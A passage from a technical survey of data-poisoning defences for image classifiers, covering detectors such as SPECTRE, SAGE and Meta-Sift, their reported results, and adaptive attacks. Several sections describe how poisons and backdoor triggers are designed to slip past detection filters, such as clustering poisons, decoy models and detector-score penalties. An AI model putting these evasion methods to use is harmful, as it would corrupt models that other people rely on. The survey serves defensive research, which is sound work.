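This works if the poisons account for much of the variation in their class. Suppose they make up a share *u* of the class, and their average features differ from those of the clean examples by a vector *d*. The difference adds *u*(1 − *u*)‖*d*‖² to the variance along *d*. If the clean frogs have a standard deviation of σ along their most variable direction, the average poison must be about 3.3σ from the average clean frog to add an equal amount of variance when poisons make up 10% of the class, and about 10σ when they make up 1%.

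*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced the method and reports that it often removed every corrupted example. After removal, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. But these results are for dirty-label attacks. An aeroplane labelled "frog" differs greatly from real frogs, so *d* is large.

Clean-label poisons can be much harder to separate. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the researchers told the spectral detector which class contained the poisons and had it remove 135 of the 800 images in that class. The class contained 100 poisons, so removing images at random would have caught about 17. In most of the class pairs they tried, the detector found none, and in the best case it found almost half. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the features of the poisons and those of the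 clean images.

SPECTRE is a refinement that first estimates the average and spread of each class with robust statistics, which a minority of bad examples can't easily distort. It then rescales the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Without this step, the large, ordinary differences between frog photographs could hide a small shift in a direction where clean examples vary little.

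Activation clustering divides the final-layer features of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. This assumes that the poisoned examples form a separate group. A clean class can also have subgroups, such as frogs on leaves and frogs in water, and the method might flag one of those instead. FLARE, a more recent method, combines unusual activations from all the layers of a network, splits the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one.

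### Isolated gradients and deliberate confusion

EPIC groups training examples by their gradients and drops those that are isolated from the rest. It repeats this during training and needs no verified examples. However, a rare but genuine image can also have an isolated gradient, since few other images would change the model in the same way.

Confusion Training deliberately disrupts ordinary learning by training a model on the suspect dataset together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels prevent the model from learning the usual connection between an image's content and its label, but it can still learn that a trigger goes with a label such as "frog". Any images that the model still classifies according to their labels are therefore suspicious. The method seems better suited to backdoors than to targeted attacks, whose poisons have no common trigger to learn.

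### Similarity to confirmed poisons

SAGE, which Han and colleagues developed, compares each training image with the verified set described earlier: two clean images per class and two confirmed poisons from the base class. For an image *i*, SAGE calculates

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)) *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ))

Both sums run over the verified images *j*. The vectors *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the features of images *i* and *j*, sim is the cosine of the angle between them, and *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. A larger τ gives more weight to the most similar verified images. The result is the weighted share of verified images that are poisons, from 0 to 1. SAGE removes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

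An image equally similar to all 22 verified images scores 2/22, or 9%. A clean frog scores just under 50% if it resembles the two clean frogs and the two poisoned ones equally and has little in common with the other 18 images. SAGE then depends on small differences between clean and poisoned frogs to tell them apart. If the verified set had no clean frogs, nearly every frog in the dataset would resemble the poisons most, and SAGE would remove it.

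This probably explains why the choice of verified clean images matters so much. SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues chose the verified images at random, but only about 180 to 220 when every class was equally represented. Their main results imply higher figures for balanced sets, 347 to 505 at δ = 8, but these are still far below 1,500.

Han and colleagues compute the features with a network they train only on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes that is separate from the suspect data. In each training step, the network predicts the labels of some images from their similarity to others, so it learns to place images of the same class close together. Training takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

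Such a network is trained to place all images of a class together, so it isn't obvious why it would separate a clean image of a frog from one whose pixels have changed by up to 8 levels. The published results show a clear separation on CIFAR-10 but don't fully explain it. Han and colleagues say the method may work less well on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as medical scans. A replication by another group would be particularly valuable.

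### Results on the same attacks

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with other detectors on the same poisoned datasets. The next table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with δ = 16, averaged over 20 trials. Each cell gives the attack success rate after the defence, how many of the 500 poisons were found, and how many of the 50,000 images were removed in total.

| Defence | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
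|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / – / – | 100% / – / – | 95% / – / – |
| SAGE | 0% / 497 / 769 | 0% / 496 / 832 | 5% / 480 / 897 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% / 85 / 273 | 0% / 176 / 363 | 10% / 39 / 225 |
| EPIC | 0% / 454 / 9,190 | 15% / 481 / 9,237 | 5% / 60 / 20,174 |
| Meta-Sift, used as a filter | 25% / 42 / 1,000 | 35% / 84 / 1,000 | 40% / 51 / 1,000 |
| Confusion Training | 5% / not reported | 70% / not reported | 15% / not reported |

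Gradient matching succeeded 5% of the time against both SAGE and EPIC, but EPIC removed 40% of the dataset and SAGE removed less than 2%. The 20,174 images EPIC removed included only 60 poisons, while removing the same number at random would have caught about 202. At least by EPIC's measure, most gradient-matching poisons were less isolated than ordinary images.

The results on Tiny ImageNet were weaker. SAGE found 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons and removed 61 clean images. Attack success fell from 30% to 10%, but that drop, from six successes to two in 20 trials, could easily be due to chance. EPIC removed about 40,000 of the 100,000 images and left the success rate at 30%.

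Backdoors were harder to stop. The next table shows the share of triggered test images that still produced the attacker's answer, averaged over ten runs. The "odd image" columns are for the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, which puts a trigger on unusual members of the base class.

| Defence | Narcissus | Odd images, patch | Odd images, blended picture | Odd images, stripes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
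| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| Confusion Training | 10% | 81% | 57% | 76% | 91–95% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |

Activation clustering almost stopped Narcissus but had hardly any effect on the attacks that use unusual images. Narcissus adds the same strong sign of the base class to every poison, so the poisons probably form the tight group that the method is designed to detect. Poisons made from unusual images are already scattered. FLARE suppressed all four attacks, but the resulting model misclassified about half of ordinary images.

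SAGE offers the best compromise in this table, but it leaves attack success rates of 13% to 46%. These are high for a backdoor because the attacker can usually try more than one triggered input. At 46%, three independent tries would give an 84% chance of at least one success.

### Why attacks fail when most poisons remain

Deep k-NN found only 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%. Several things could explain why the attack mostly failed even though the defense missed most of the poisons.

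An attack may need a minimum number of poisons to work. Han and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the Tiny ImageNet result, where SAGE missed half the poisons. It fits the finding by Schwarzschild and colleagues that feature collision succeeded far more often with more poisons. But it can't easily explain the result for Deep k-NN, which left 461 poisons in the data.

The poisons may also contribute unequally, since some fail to affect the trained model. De Gaspari and colleagues designed a detector that relies on this difference. It describes each image by averages and variances at many depths of a pretrained network, using the batch normalisation layers, which adjust the scale of signals between other layers. It then removes an image if its description is closer to the average of another class than to that of its own.

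In this representation, failed poisons overlapped with clean images of the base class, while effective ones moved towards the target's class, so a detector could miss many poisons and still stop an attack. The method needs no verified examples, but it needs a robust pretrained network, and De Gaspari and colleagues designed it only for transfer learning.

There is also a less welcome explanation for the gradient matching results. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, undefended models had a clean accuracy of 94.9%. After Deep k-NN removed 225 images, less than half a percent of the data, accuracy was only 90.1%. Removing so few images is very unlikely to lower accuracy by almost five percentage points. Accuracy fell by four to seven points with every defence in this setting, however many images the defence removed.

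The defended and undefended models may have differed in some detail of their training. Han and colleagues state that they used a single fixed training recipe for the backdoor experiments, where accuracy fell much less for most defences. Gradient matching depends heavily on how the victim model is trained, so part of the fall in attack success may be unrelated to the removed images. Removing 225 images at random and retraining would test this. Until someone does, the number of poisons found is probably better evidence of how well a detector works against gradient matching than the attack's remaining success rate.

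### Where verified examples come from

SAGE's main assumption is that someone has already confirmed two poisons from the attack. In the experiments, the researchers had made the poisons themselves, so they could pick two. A real team would have to find two, and ordinary visual inspection is unlikely to help.

The best evidence on this is the 48-annotator experiment mentioned at the start, which Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) report in *META-SIFT*. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, used a different attack to poison 100 images in each set, and gave each set to three annotators. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

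The annotators found 92% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only the labels, and 89% on average when the attacker had changed both labels and images. They missed over 86% when the attacker had changed only the images, as clean-label attacks do. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. On average, the annotators also flagged 9% of the clean images.

The images in this experiment were only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues say that higher resolution might change the results. It could make subtle changes easier to see, but it would also give an attacker more pixels to alter.

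Han and colleagues accept that quick screening isn't enough and propose careful forensic examination of individual images. Suppose an expert can recognise every poison and examines the images in random order. If 1% of the images are poisoned, the expert must examine about 200 on average to find two poisons. If only 50 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, the expert must examine about 2,000. Building the verified set of 22 images can therefore require examining many times that number.

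Han and colleagues favour SAGE partly because other defences need 100 to 1,000 verified clean images, which are expensive to collect. But an expert who examines 200 images to find two poisons for SAGE also confirms about 198 clean ones, enough for some of those defences. SAGE makes more sense when someone has already found poisons in another way, for example while investigating a model's strange behaviour. If nobody has noticed the attack, SAGE has no known poisons to compare images with.

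An expert could also wrongly certify a poison as clean when building the verified set, which might cause problems, but Han and colleagues didn't test this. The formula suggests that SAGE could tolerate one such mistake. A poison equally similar to two confirmed poisons and one poison wrongly certified as clean would score up to 67%, still above the threshold.

Other defences tolerate much less contamination in the clean data they rely on. Zeng and colleagues tested five defences by adding a few poisons from standard dirty-label attacks to their supposedly clean sets.

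| Defence and its purpose | Poisons in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisons found | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD: finds poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | Area under the curve (50% is guessing) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| I-BAU: removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% |
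| Neural Cleanse: removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net: trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Clean accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic decline with less than 1% of the trusted set poisoned. That is true only of I-BAU, which failed at 0.8%. Two other defences failed at 1%, and the remaining two at 3% and 20%. But keeping the trusted set below even 1% is difficult if experts miss most clean-label poisons, because a random sample from the running example would already contain 1%.

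### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to build a clean set from a poisoned dataset without any verified examples. Their idea is that a model trained only on clean images should make large errors on poisoned ones. Meta-Sift therefore looks for a way to divide the data in two so that a model trained on one part, *B*, does as badly as possible on the rest:

choose *B* to maximise Σ *L*(θ(*B*), *x*) over all examples *x* outside *B*

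θ(*B*) is the model trained on *B*, and *L* is its loss, a measure of error. *B* must contain equal numbers from each class and at least half the data, on the assumption that most examples are clean.

Testing every possible division would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in *B*. A small network computes the weights from the losses, and Meta-Sift updates this network and the main model in turn during a single pass through the data. It repeats the process from different random starting points and checks whether each image keeps a high weight after random cropping, rotation, flipping and blurring. The images with the highest average weights in each class become the clean set.

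Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift against 12 kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. It selected 1,000 images each time, and none of them was poisoned. A random selection would have included about ten poisoned images for a clean-label attack that had poisoned a tenth of one class. They got the same result on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, and also when they altered the poisons to receive higher weights, as an attacker who knew the defence might do.

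The other automated methods tested were much less reliable, and some were worse than a random choice. One method selected images close to a reconstructed typical example of each class and treated them as safe. Against Narcissus, all 100 images it selected from the poisoned class were poisons, since such a method will select images with an exaggerated sign of their class over genuine photographs.

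The clean sets selected by Meta-Sift also worked in practice. When I-BAU used 1,000 images chosen at random from a poisoned traffic-sign dataset, a standard backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. With images selected by Meta-Sift instead, the success rate was 11%, about the same as with images known to be clean.

Meta-Sift is reliable only for selecting a small subset, roughly 5% of the data, which is too little to train a good model. Its lower rankings are much less informative. Han and colleagues used them to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images and caught at most 105 of 500 poisons. This result is a good reason not to use Meta-Sift as a filter, but it isn't evidence against using it to select a small subset, as Zeng and colleagues intended.

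### False positives when poisons are rare

In the running example, nearly half the images that a very good detector flags can be clean, and the share rises as poisons become rarer. Let *R* be a detector's recall, *F* the share of clean examples it flags by mistake and ε the poison rate. The share of flagged examples that are really poisons, called precision, is

precision = *R*ε / (*R*ε + *F*(1 − ε))

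Suppose a detector flags 99% of poisoned images and 1% of clean ones. The expected results for a dataset of 50,000 images are as follows.

| Poisons in the dataset | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 495 | 50% |
| 50 | about 50 | about 500 | 9% |
| 5 | about 5 | about 500 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Only the number of poisons changes, and the team doesn't know this number. To keep precision at 50% with 50 poisons, the detector could flag only one clean image in a thousand. The problem gets worse as the dataset grows, because some attacks need roughly the same number of poisons whatever the dataset's size.

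How much low precision matters depends on what the team does with the flagged images. Discarding all 550 in the second row would remove about 1% of the data, which is too little to hurt most models. The discarded images may come mostly from one class, though. SAGE removed 417 clean images in the gradient-matching experiment, and if all of them were frogs, the training set would have lost 9% of its clean frog images.

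Low precision matters more if someone has to act on each alert. A team can't fairly accuse a supplier over a flag that is wrong nine times out of ten. Sending the flagged images to annotators wouldn't solve the problem either, since they would probably approve most of the poisoned ones.

### Detecting a known method

Detection is much easier when the defender knows how the attacker made the poisons and can make more of them, as with Nightshade, a public tool for artists. Nightshade makes small changes to a picture of a dog, for example, so that a person still sees a dog that matches the caption, but an image generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to draw something else when asked for a dog. The tool is meant to discourage companies from training on art without permission, so the person who poisons a picture may be its rightful owner, and the company that wants to remove the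 poison may have no right to use the picture.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used publicly available tools such as Nightshade to produce as many poisoned examples as they needed, then trained a detector on them. The detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and made no mistakes on clean ones. A single model could also recognise images altered by other tools, including Glaze, which protects an artist's style from imitation.

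*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, which uses a neural network to reconstruct only the pattern that a protection tool added to a picture. LightShed then measures the pattern's entropy, roughly how much variety it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as altered and subtracts the pattern to recover something close to the original. This works because the tools' changes have a fairly regular structure, which a network can learn from examples.

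Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent. The researchers present LightShed as a reason to build better protection, not as a product for removing it. But their result is encouraging for a company worried about malicious poison, as long as the attacker uses a tool the company can obtain.

Other detectors tailored to one attack have reached equally high scores. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) studied an attack that lowers a model's overall accuracy and isn't clean-label. Its poisons lie unusually close together, near the centre of the wrong class, so a search for isolated examples would tend to miss them. Two simple distance rules based on this clustering found every poison with no false positives on both image datasets.

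A detection method that doesn't require knowing the trigger can still depend on a known attack. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests trained models that answer questions about images. It adds noise to 100 clean images, so that a model has to guess more of what each one shows, and counts the words the model invents. Clean models tend to invent many different words, while models with a backdoor tend to repeat the attacker's words. The method identified poisoned models with more than 90% accuracy, but Guo and colleagues set its alert threshold using a model they knew was poisoned, and their main tests cover attacks that alter labels. An alert would give a team reason to distrust the model but wouldn't identify the training examples responsible.

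## When the attacker designs for the detector

Researchers usually test a detector on attacks published before it existed. A real attacker can read about the detector and design poisons to pass it. Such an adaptive attacker may get past a detector that caught every earlier attack.

### What tests on known attacks leave open

Suppose a team tests a detector against five known attacks, and the most effective one still succeeds in 10% of trials. An attacker could simply use that one, so the worst-case success rate is at least 10%. But the test sets no upper limit, because a sixth attack might succeed every time. If *s*(*a*) is the success rate of attack *a* against the defence, *T* is the set of attacks tested and *A* is the set of all attacks within the attacker's means, then

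max *s*(*a*) over *T* ≤ max *s*(*a*) over *A*

More trials make the left-hand side more precise but leave the right-hand side unknown.

Accidental faults are easier to check for than attacks. A broken sensor's errors don't change in response to the check, so last year's faults are a reasonable guide to next year's. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) similarly argue in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples so that each one looks normal.

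In an adaptive evaluation, researchers who know how a defence works try to beat it. Their success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since someone else may find a better attack, but it is much more informative than the rate for attacks that weren't designed against that defence. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every attack up to a given size.

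### Filters as constraints

Koh and colleagues tested five filters that remove unusual training examples. In each test, the defender used one filter to discard the most unusual 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

| Filter | Removes examples that | How the attack passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | lie far from the average of their class | Keeps each poison within the permitted distance |
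| Slab | lie far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | Keeps each poison within the permitted distance |
| Training loss | fit badly with a model trained on all the data | Chooses poisons that the poisoned model will fit well |
| Singular-value decomposition | lie far outside the directions that explain most of the variation in the data | Puts the poisons close together |
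| Nearest neighbours | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Puts the poisons close together |

Every existing attack that the researchers tried failed against these filters. Their own attacks treat the filters as constraints on where the poisons can go:

maximise *L*(θ(*P*)) subject to *u*ⱼ(*p*) < τⱼ for every poison *p* and filter *j*

*P* is the set of poisons, θ(*P*) is the model trained on the clean data and *P*, and *L* is that model's loss on the test data. The score *u*ⱼ(*p*) measures how unusual poison *p* is by the criterion of filter *j*, which removes *p* if the score reaches τⱼ. For the first two filters, the attacker can calculate the limits from clean data alone, because a small share of poison barely moves a class average.

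The last two filters are easier to influence. A poison with five others beside it has a close fifth-nearest neighbour, however far the group is from the genuine data. Koh and colleagues prove that this clustering does not weaken the attack for two common kinds of linear classifier, provided that the permitted region for each class is convex, because copies of just two points can produce any model that many different poisons can. Small random differences between the copies would get them past a rule against duplicates.

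The training-loss filter is harder to plan for because its scores depend on the trained model, which the poisons influence. Two of the three attacks in the paper solve this with a decoy, a model that makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker looks for poisons that pull training towards the decoy and that the decoy fits well. If training produces a model close to the decoy, the poisons have a low loss and the filter keeps them.

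Adding about 124 planted emails to the 4,137 genuine ones in the Enron spam dataset, or 3% poison, raised the error rate from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews, 750 planted reviews raised the error rate from 12% to 29%. Both results are for whichever filter limited the damage most.

The attacks needed both clustering and a decoy to work this well. An earlier version without clustering never pushed the Enron error rate above 11% under the training-loss and singular-value filters, and a version without a decoy reached only 10% under the training-loss filter. The fastest attack took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17%, so an attacker would have time to try many variations.

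### What carries over to correct labels

These attacks are indiscriminate, meaning they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. A team with a trustworthy test set would notice a rise from 3% to 24% before releasing the model. The attacks also aren't clean-label. The attacker chooses each poison's label as well as its content, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert wouldn't necessarily agree with the labels. The figures of 24% and 29% therefore don't show how often a clean-label attack would succeed.

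The method is easier to carry over than the results. A correct label and a limit on pixel changes are simply further constraints, and two of the three attacks work for any choice of test examples, including a single target. An attacker who uses gradient matching could also add the detector's score to the usual objective and minimise

*B*(Δ) + λ Σ *u*(*p*ᵢ)

Here *B*(Δ) measures how far the poisons' combined gradient is from the direction the attacker wants, and *u*(*p*ᵢ) is the detector's score for poison *i*. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary attack. A larger λ gives more weight to avoiding detection and usually makes the attack less effective.

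A clean-label attacker has less freedom than the attacker Koh and colleagues studied, because they can't choose labels and can make only small changes to each image. But a targeted attacker has an easier goal, since they need to change only one of the model's answers. It isn't obvious which difference matters more. Koh and colleagues worked with linear classifiers, for which training has a single best solution, and they leave open whether their attacks would remain effective against neural networks.

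### Backdoors that don't form a cluster

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all rely on poisoned and clean examples separating in a neural network's feature space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two backdoor attacks designed to prevent this separation.

They reasoned that poisons separate because the network learns to treat the trigger as an overwhelming sign of the attacker's class. Their attacks therefore also put the trigger on images from various classes and keep the correct labels. The network can't fit these data from the trigger alone, so it has to use the rest of the image too. Each triggered training image also carries only a faint or partial version of the trigger, and the version varies between images, so the poisons spread out in feature space. After the model's release, the attacker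 uses a stronger trigger to offset the effect of the correctly labelled images.

In tests on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons from each of six existing attacks, after which none of them worked more than 8% of the time. Against the two new attacks, it removed 7% and 0% of the poisons, and the attacks still worked 69% and 95% of the time. Someone who saw only the first six results could reasonably have thought that SPECTRE almost solved the problem.

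The drawback of avoiding detection is clearest in a test of the first new attack, which blends a second picture into each image. Qi and colleagues kept the number of mislabelled poisoned images at 150 and varied the number of correctly labelled images that contained the trigger.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Attack success, no defence | Poisons SPECTRE removed | Attack success after SPECTRE |
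|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 67% | 9% |
| 50 | 87% | 45% | 29% |
| 100 | 84% | 37% | 38% |
| 150 | 77% | 7% | 69% |
| 200 | 74% | 0% | 78% |
| 300 | 66% | 0% | 58% |
| 450 | 57% | 0% | 63% |

Adding about 200 of these images works best against SPECTRE. It raises the attack's success rate after filtering from 9% to 78% but lowers its success rate without a defence by 15 percentage points, so an attacker who expects no defence has no reason to add any. Adding more than 200 weakens the attack and brings no further benefit. The figures are averages of three runs, so small differences, including the rise from 74% to 78% after filtering, are probably due to chance.

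The attacker can't make up for lost strength just by adding more poison, because the attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images. The new attacks were also worse at evading some detectors on other data. On a traffic-sign dataset, spectral signatures removed 43% and 74% of their poisons, but also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean images.

Poisons that avoid one kind of defence may still fail against another. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then train the model to ignore it. It reduced the success rate of the second new attack, which uses small patches, from 97.5% to 2%, but the blended version still worked 72% of the time.

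A filter on the released model's inputs creates a similar trade-off. Qi and colleagues tested the patch attack with four triggers against a filter called STRIP. The strongest trigger fooled the model 97.5% of the time, but STRIP flagged 99% of the inputs with it. A weaker trigger fooled the model 60% of the time and was flagged 35% of the time, while the weakest fooled it 26% of the time and was flagged 5% of the time. If fooling the model and passing the filter were independent, attempts with these triggers would do both about 1%, 39% and 24% of the time. The true figures are probably lower, since the inputs that fool the model are likely to be the easiest to flag. An intermediate trigger still looks like the attacker's best choice.

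Neither of the new attacks is clean-label, because 150 of the planted images have wrong labels, and a label-error finder might catch some of those. One of the six existing attacks was clean-label, and SPECTRE removed all of its poisons. But in the comparison by Han and colleagues, SPECTRE had almost no effect on the clean-label attack that puts a patch on odd images, even though nobody designed that attack to evade it. Clean-label poisons can therefore avoid forming a separate cluster even without an adaptive attacker.

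### Planted patterns and natural ones

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detector, however good, can find every backdoor from the data alone.

1. Classical statistics can protect a calculation from a minority of bad examples, but the guarantees depend on knowing something about the good ones, such as that they follow a bell curve.
2. Nobody has a comparable mathematical description of ordinary photographs.
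3. A trigger is a pattern that occurs in a few training images and makes the model more likely to choose a certain class. Many natural patterns do the same.
4. A detector therefore needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack to decide which of these patterns someone planted.

The third step rests on examples. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the correct labels alone. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. Similarly, even without an attack, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 model more likely to label an image "deer".

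The hat example also shows why the fourth step follows. Two identical datasets could include pictures of cats wearing hats, supplied by an attacker in one case and by cat owners in the other. A detector that receives only the dataset must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong about one of them. It can do better only by assuming that one origin is more likely, or by using information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied each picture.

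Each group of defences makes a different assumption, which gives an adaptive attacker something to violate:

- Some detectors assume that poisons separate in feature space, which Qi and colleagues showed how to avoid.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape. A hat is neither small nor a fixed patch.
- A third group assumes that training on the poisons doesn't help the model classify clean data. Clean-label poisons can break this assumption, because a correctly labelled frog can still teach the model something about frogs.
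- Some certified methods assume that a model can do well using only patterns that occur in many examples, although rare patterns often matter for accuracy.

The argument relies on examples, so it doesn't prove that detection is hopeless. The pasted hats are only somewhat realistic, and most published triggers look nothing like a natural object. The argument also doesn't cover a defender with outside information, such as confirmed poisons or an earlier copy of the data. Because it concerns triggers, it doesn't directly apply to an attack on one unmodified image.

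Khaddaj and colleagues make an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score for the given label on images with a pattern when exactly *k* training images contain it. The pattern's strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

or how much one more example changes the result. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10. They then removed the 10% of training images that seemed most closely connected with the strongest patterns. In four clean-label tests, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 42% and 76% to about 84%, at a cost of two to three percentage points of clean accuracy.

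They defend the assumption by pointing out that if a natural pattern were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that pattern. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker who wants aeroplanes classified as frogs would gain nothing from antlers, however strongly the model associates them with "deer", and may be satisfied with a weaker trigger that leads to "frog".

The method can also fail when there is too much poison. In one dirty-label test with 5% poison, the model had already learned the trigger so well that one more example made no difference, and the estimated strength was close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem in that test, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which share to use.

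Koh and colleagues doubt that better models of normal data would be enough to stop poisoning, because for many distributions an attacker can distort the overall statistics with examples that each look entirely plausible. Even a defender who knew exactly what clean data looks like could therefore miss the attack.

### What real attackers lack

The strongest attacks in these studies assume a well-informed attacker, and defenders can reasonably object that real attackers know less. Koh's attacker normally sees the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. Without the test data, the best attack on Enron raised the error rate to 19% instead of 24%, and the weakest raised it to 11% instead of 18%. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function, the training-loss filter greatly reduced the damage, although the attacks still passed the other four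 filters.

Clean-label attacks can become even less effective when the attacker lacks information, as bullseye polytope did against networks of an unfamiliar design. Practical limits on the poisons can also weaken an attack. In Severi and colleagues' malware experiments, the trigger that best evaded detection was also the weakest.

Many attackers also get little feedback. Someone who puts poisoned pictures on a website may never learn whether a company collected them, which filter it used or how many poisons survived. That makes it hard to balance stealth and strength well, as the 200 extra images did in Qi's experiment. A spammer, by contrast, can open an email account and see which messages reach the inbox.

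These are good reasons to expect most attacks to be less successful than the best laboratory ones, but not to skip adaptive tests. Popular pretrained networks and many detectors are public, and an attacker can practise on substitutes. A defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know about it may also stop working when an employee leaves or the company publishes a description. Koh and colleagues follow the usual security practice of designing for an attacker who may have this information.

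### What an adaptive evaluation should include

An adaptive evaluation should contain at least the following.

- **An attack on this particular defence.** Running old attacks with a larger pixel budget isn't enough. The attack should use the detector's score, or break the assumption behind it.
- **Several levels of knowledge.** One attacker might have the exact detector, another a substitute trained on similar data, and a third only a general description. The differences show how much the defence depends on secrecy.
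- **A range of compromises between stealth and strength.** Testing only the stealthiest version could make a defence look better than it is. In the SPECTRE experiment, 450 extra images gave a success rate of 63%, but 200 gave 78%.
- **All the checks the team will use.** Koh and colleagues designed each attack to pass five filters, because an attacker may not know which one to expect. If a pipeline runs several checks together, the test should too.
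- **Results after retraining.** The number of poisons found isn't enough, since an attack can fail when many remain or succeed when few do. The results should also include clean accuracy and the number of clean examples removed.

Zeng and colleagues partly tested Meta-Sift against attackers who adapt to it. They altered poisons to get higher weights from Meta-Sift, and it still selected a clean subset. Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on SAGE but didn't run any, so the low success rates they report for targeted attacks apply only to attackers who don't adapt to SAGE.

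An attacker could try to make the poisons less similar to the verified poisons or more similar to the verified clean images. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker without the weights of SAGE's network can't calculate these similarities directly and won't know which images the defender will verify. They make no claim about an attacker who does know the verified set. Lacking the weights may be a fairly weak obstacle, because the network trains on a public dataset by a published method and an attacker could train a similar one. It is an open question whether poisons designed for the copy would also pass the original.

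Han and colleagues consider it a more fundamental strategy to make the poisons unlike one another. SAGE searches for images that resemble two confirmed poisons, so it could miss many of the others if the poisons have little in common. The attacker wouldn't need SAGE's weights or the verified set. They expect that varying the poisons would make each one less effective, but nobody knows by how much.

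Two results suggest that this strategy deserves a test. Qi and colleagues varied their triggers and their backdoors still worked, though wrong labels helped. SAGE was also less effective against the backdoors on odd images than against Narcissus, whose poisons all carry the same pattern. Han and colleagues suggest two future experiments, one penalizing similarity to a verified set when making the poisons and the other rewarding differences between the poisons.

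## Training methods that limit the effect of poison

A team that can't count on filtering out every poisoned example before training can change how it trains the model so that the remaining ones do less harm. This approach, called robust training, aims for a model that gives the right answer despite the poisoned examples, so the team doesn't need to know which ones they are.

Most of these methods are supported only by test results, and an adaptive attacker may do better than the attacks tested. A few come with a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction can't change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples. Nearly all of these methods lower accuracy on clean data.

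### Mixing training images

Strong data augmentation changes the training images much more than the usual shifts and crops do. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% frog and 30% ship is labeled 70% "frog" and 30% "ship". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label by area. Both disturb the exact pixel changes that a poison depends on. CutMix probably also trains the network not to rely on any single patch, which makes a patch less effective as a trigger.

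In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) found that CutMix greatly weakened a backdoor and raised validation accuracy by 9%. Accuracy gains that large aren't typical. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested a version of CutMix against a backdoor attack that put a small patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Attack success fell from 70% to 26% when the patch was a noisy checkerboard and from 80% to 26% when it was the Firefox logo, while accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point.

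When the pasted patches were random noise instead of pieces of other images, the checkerboard trigger still worked only 30% of the time, but the logo trigger worked 66% of the time. A defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so pieces of real images seem the safer choice.

### Training against simulated poisons

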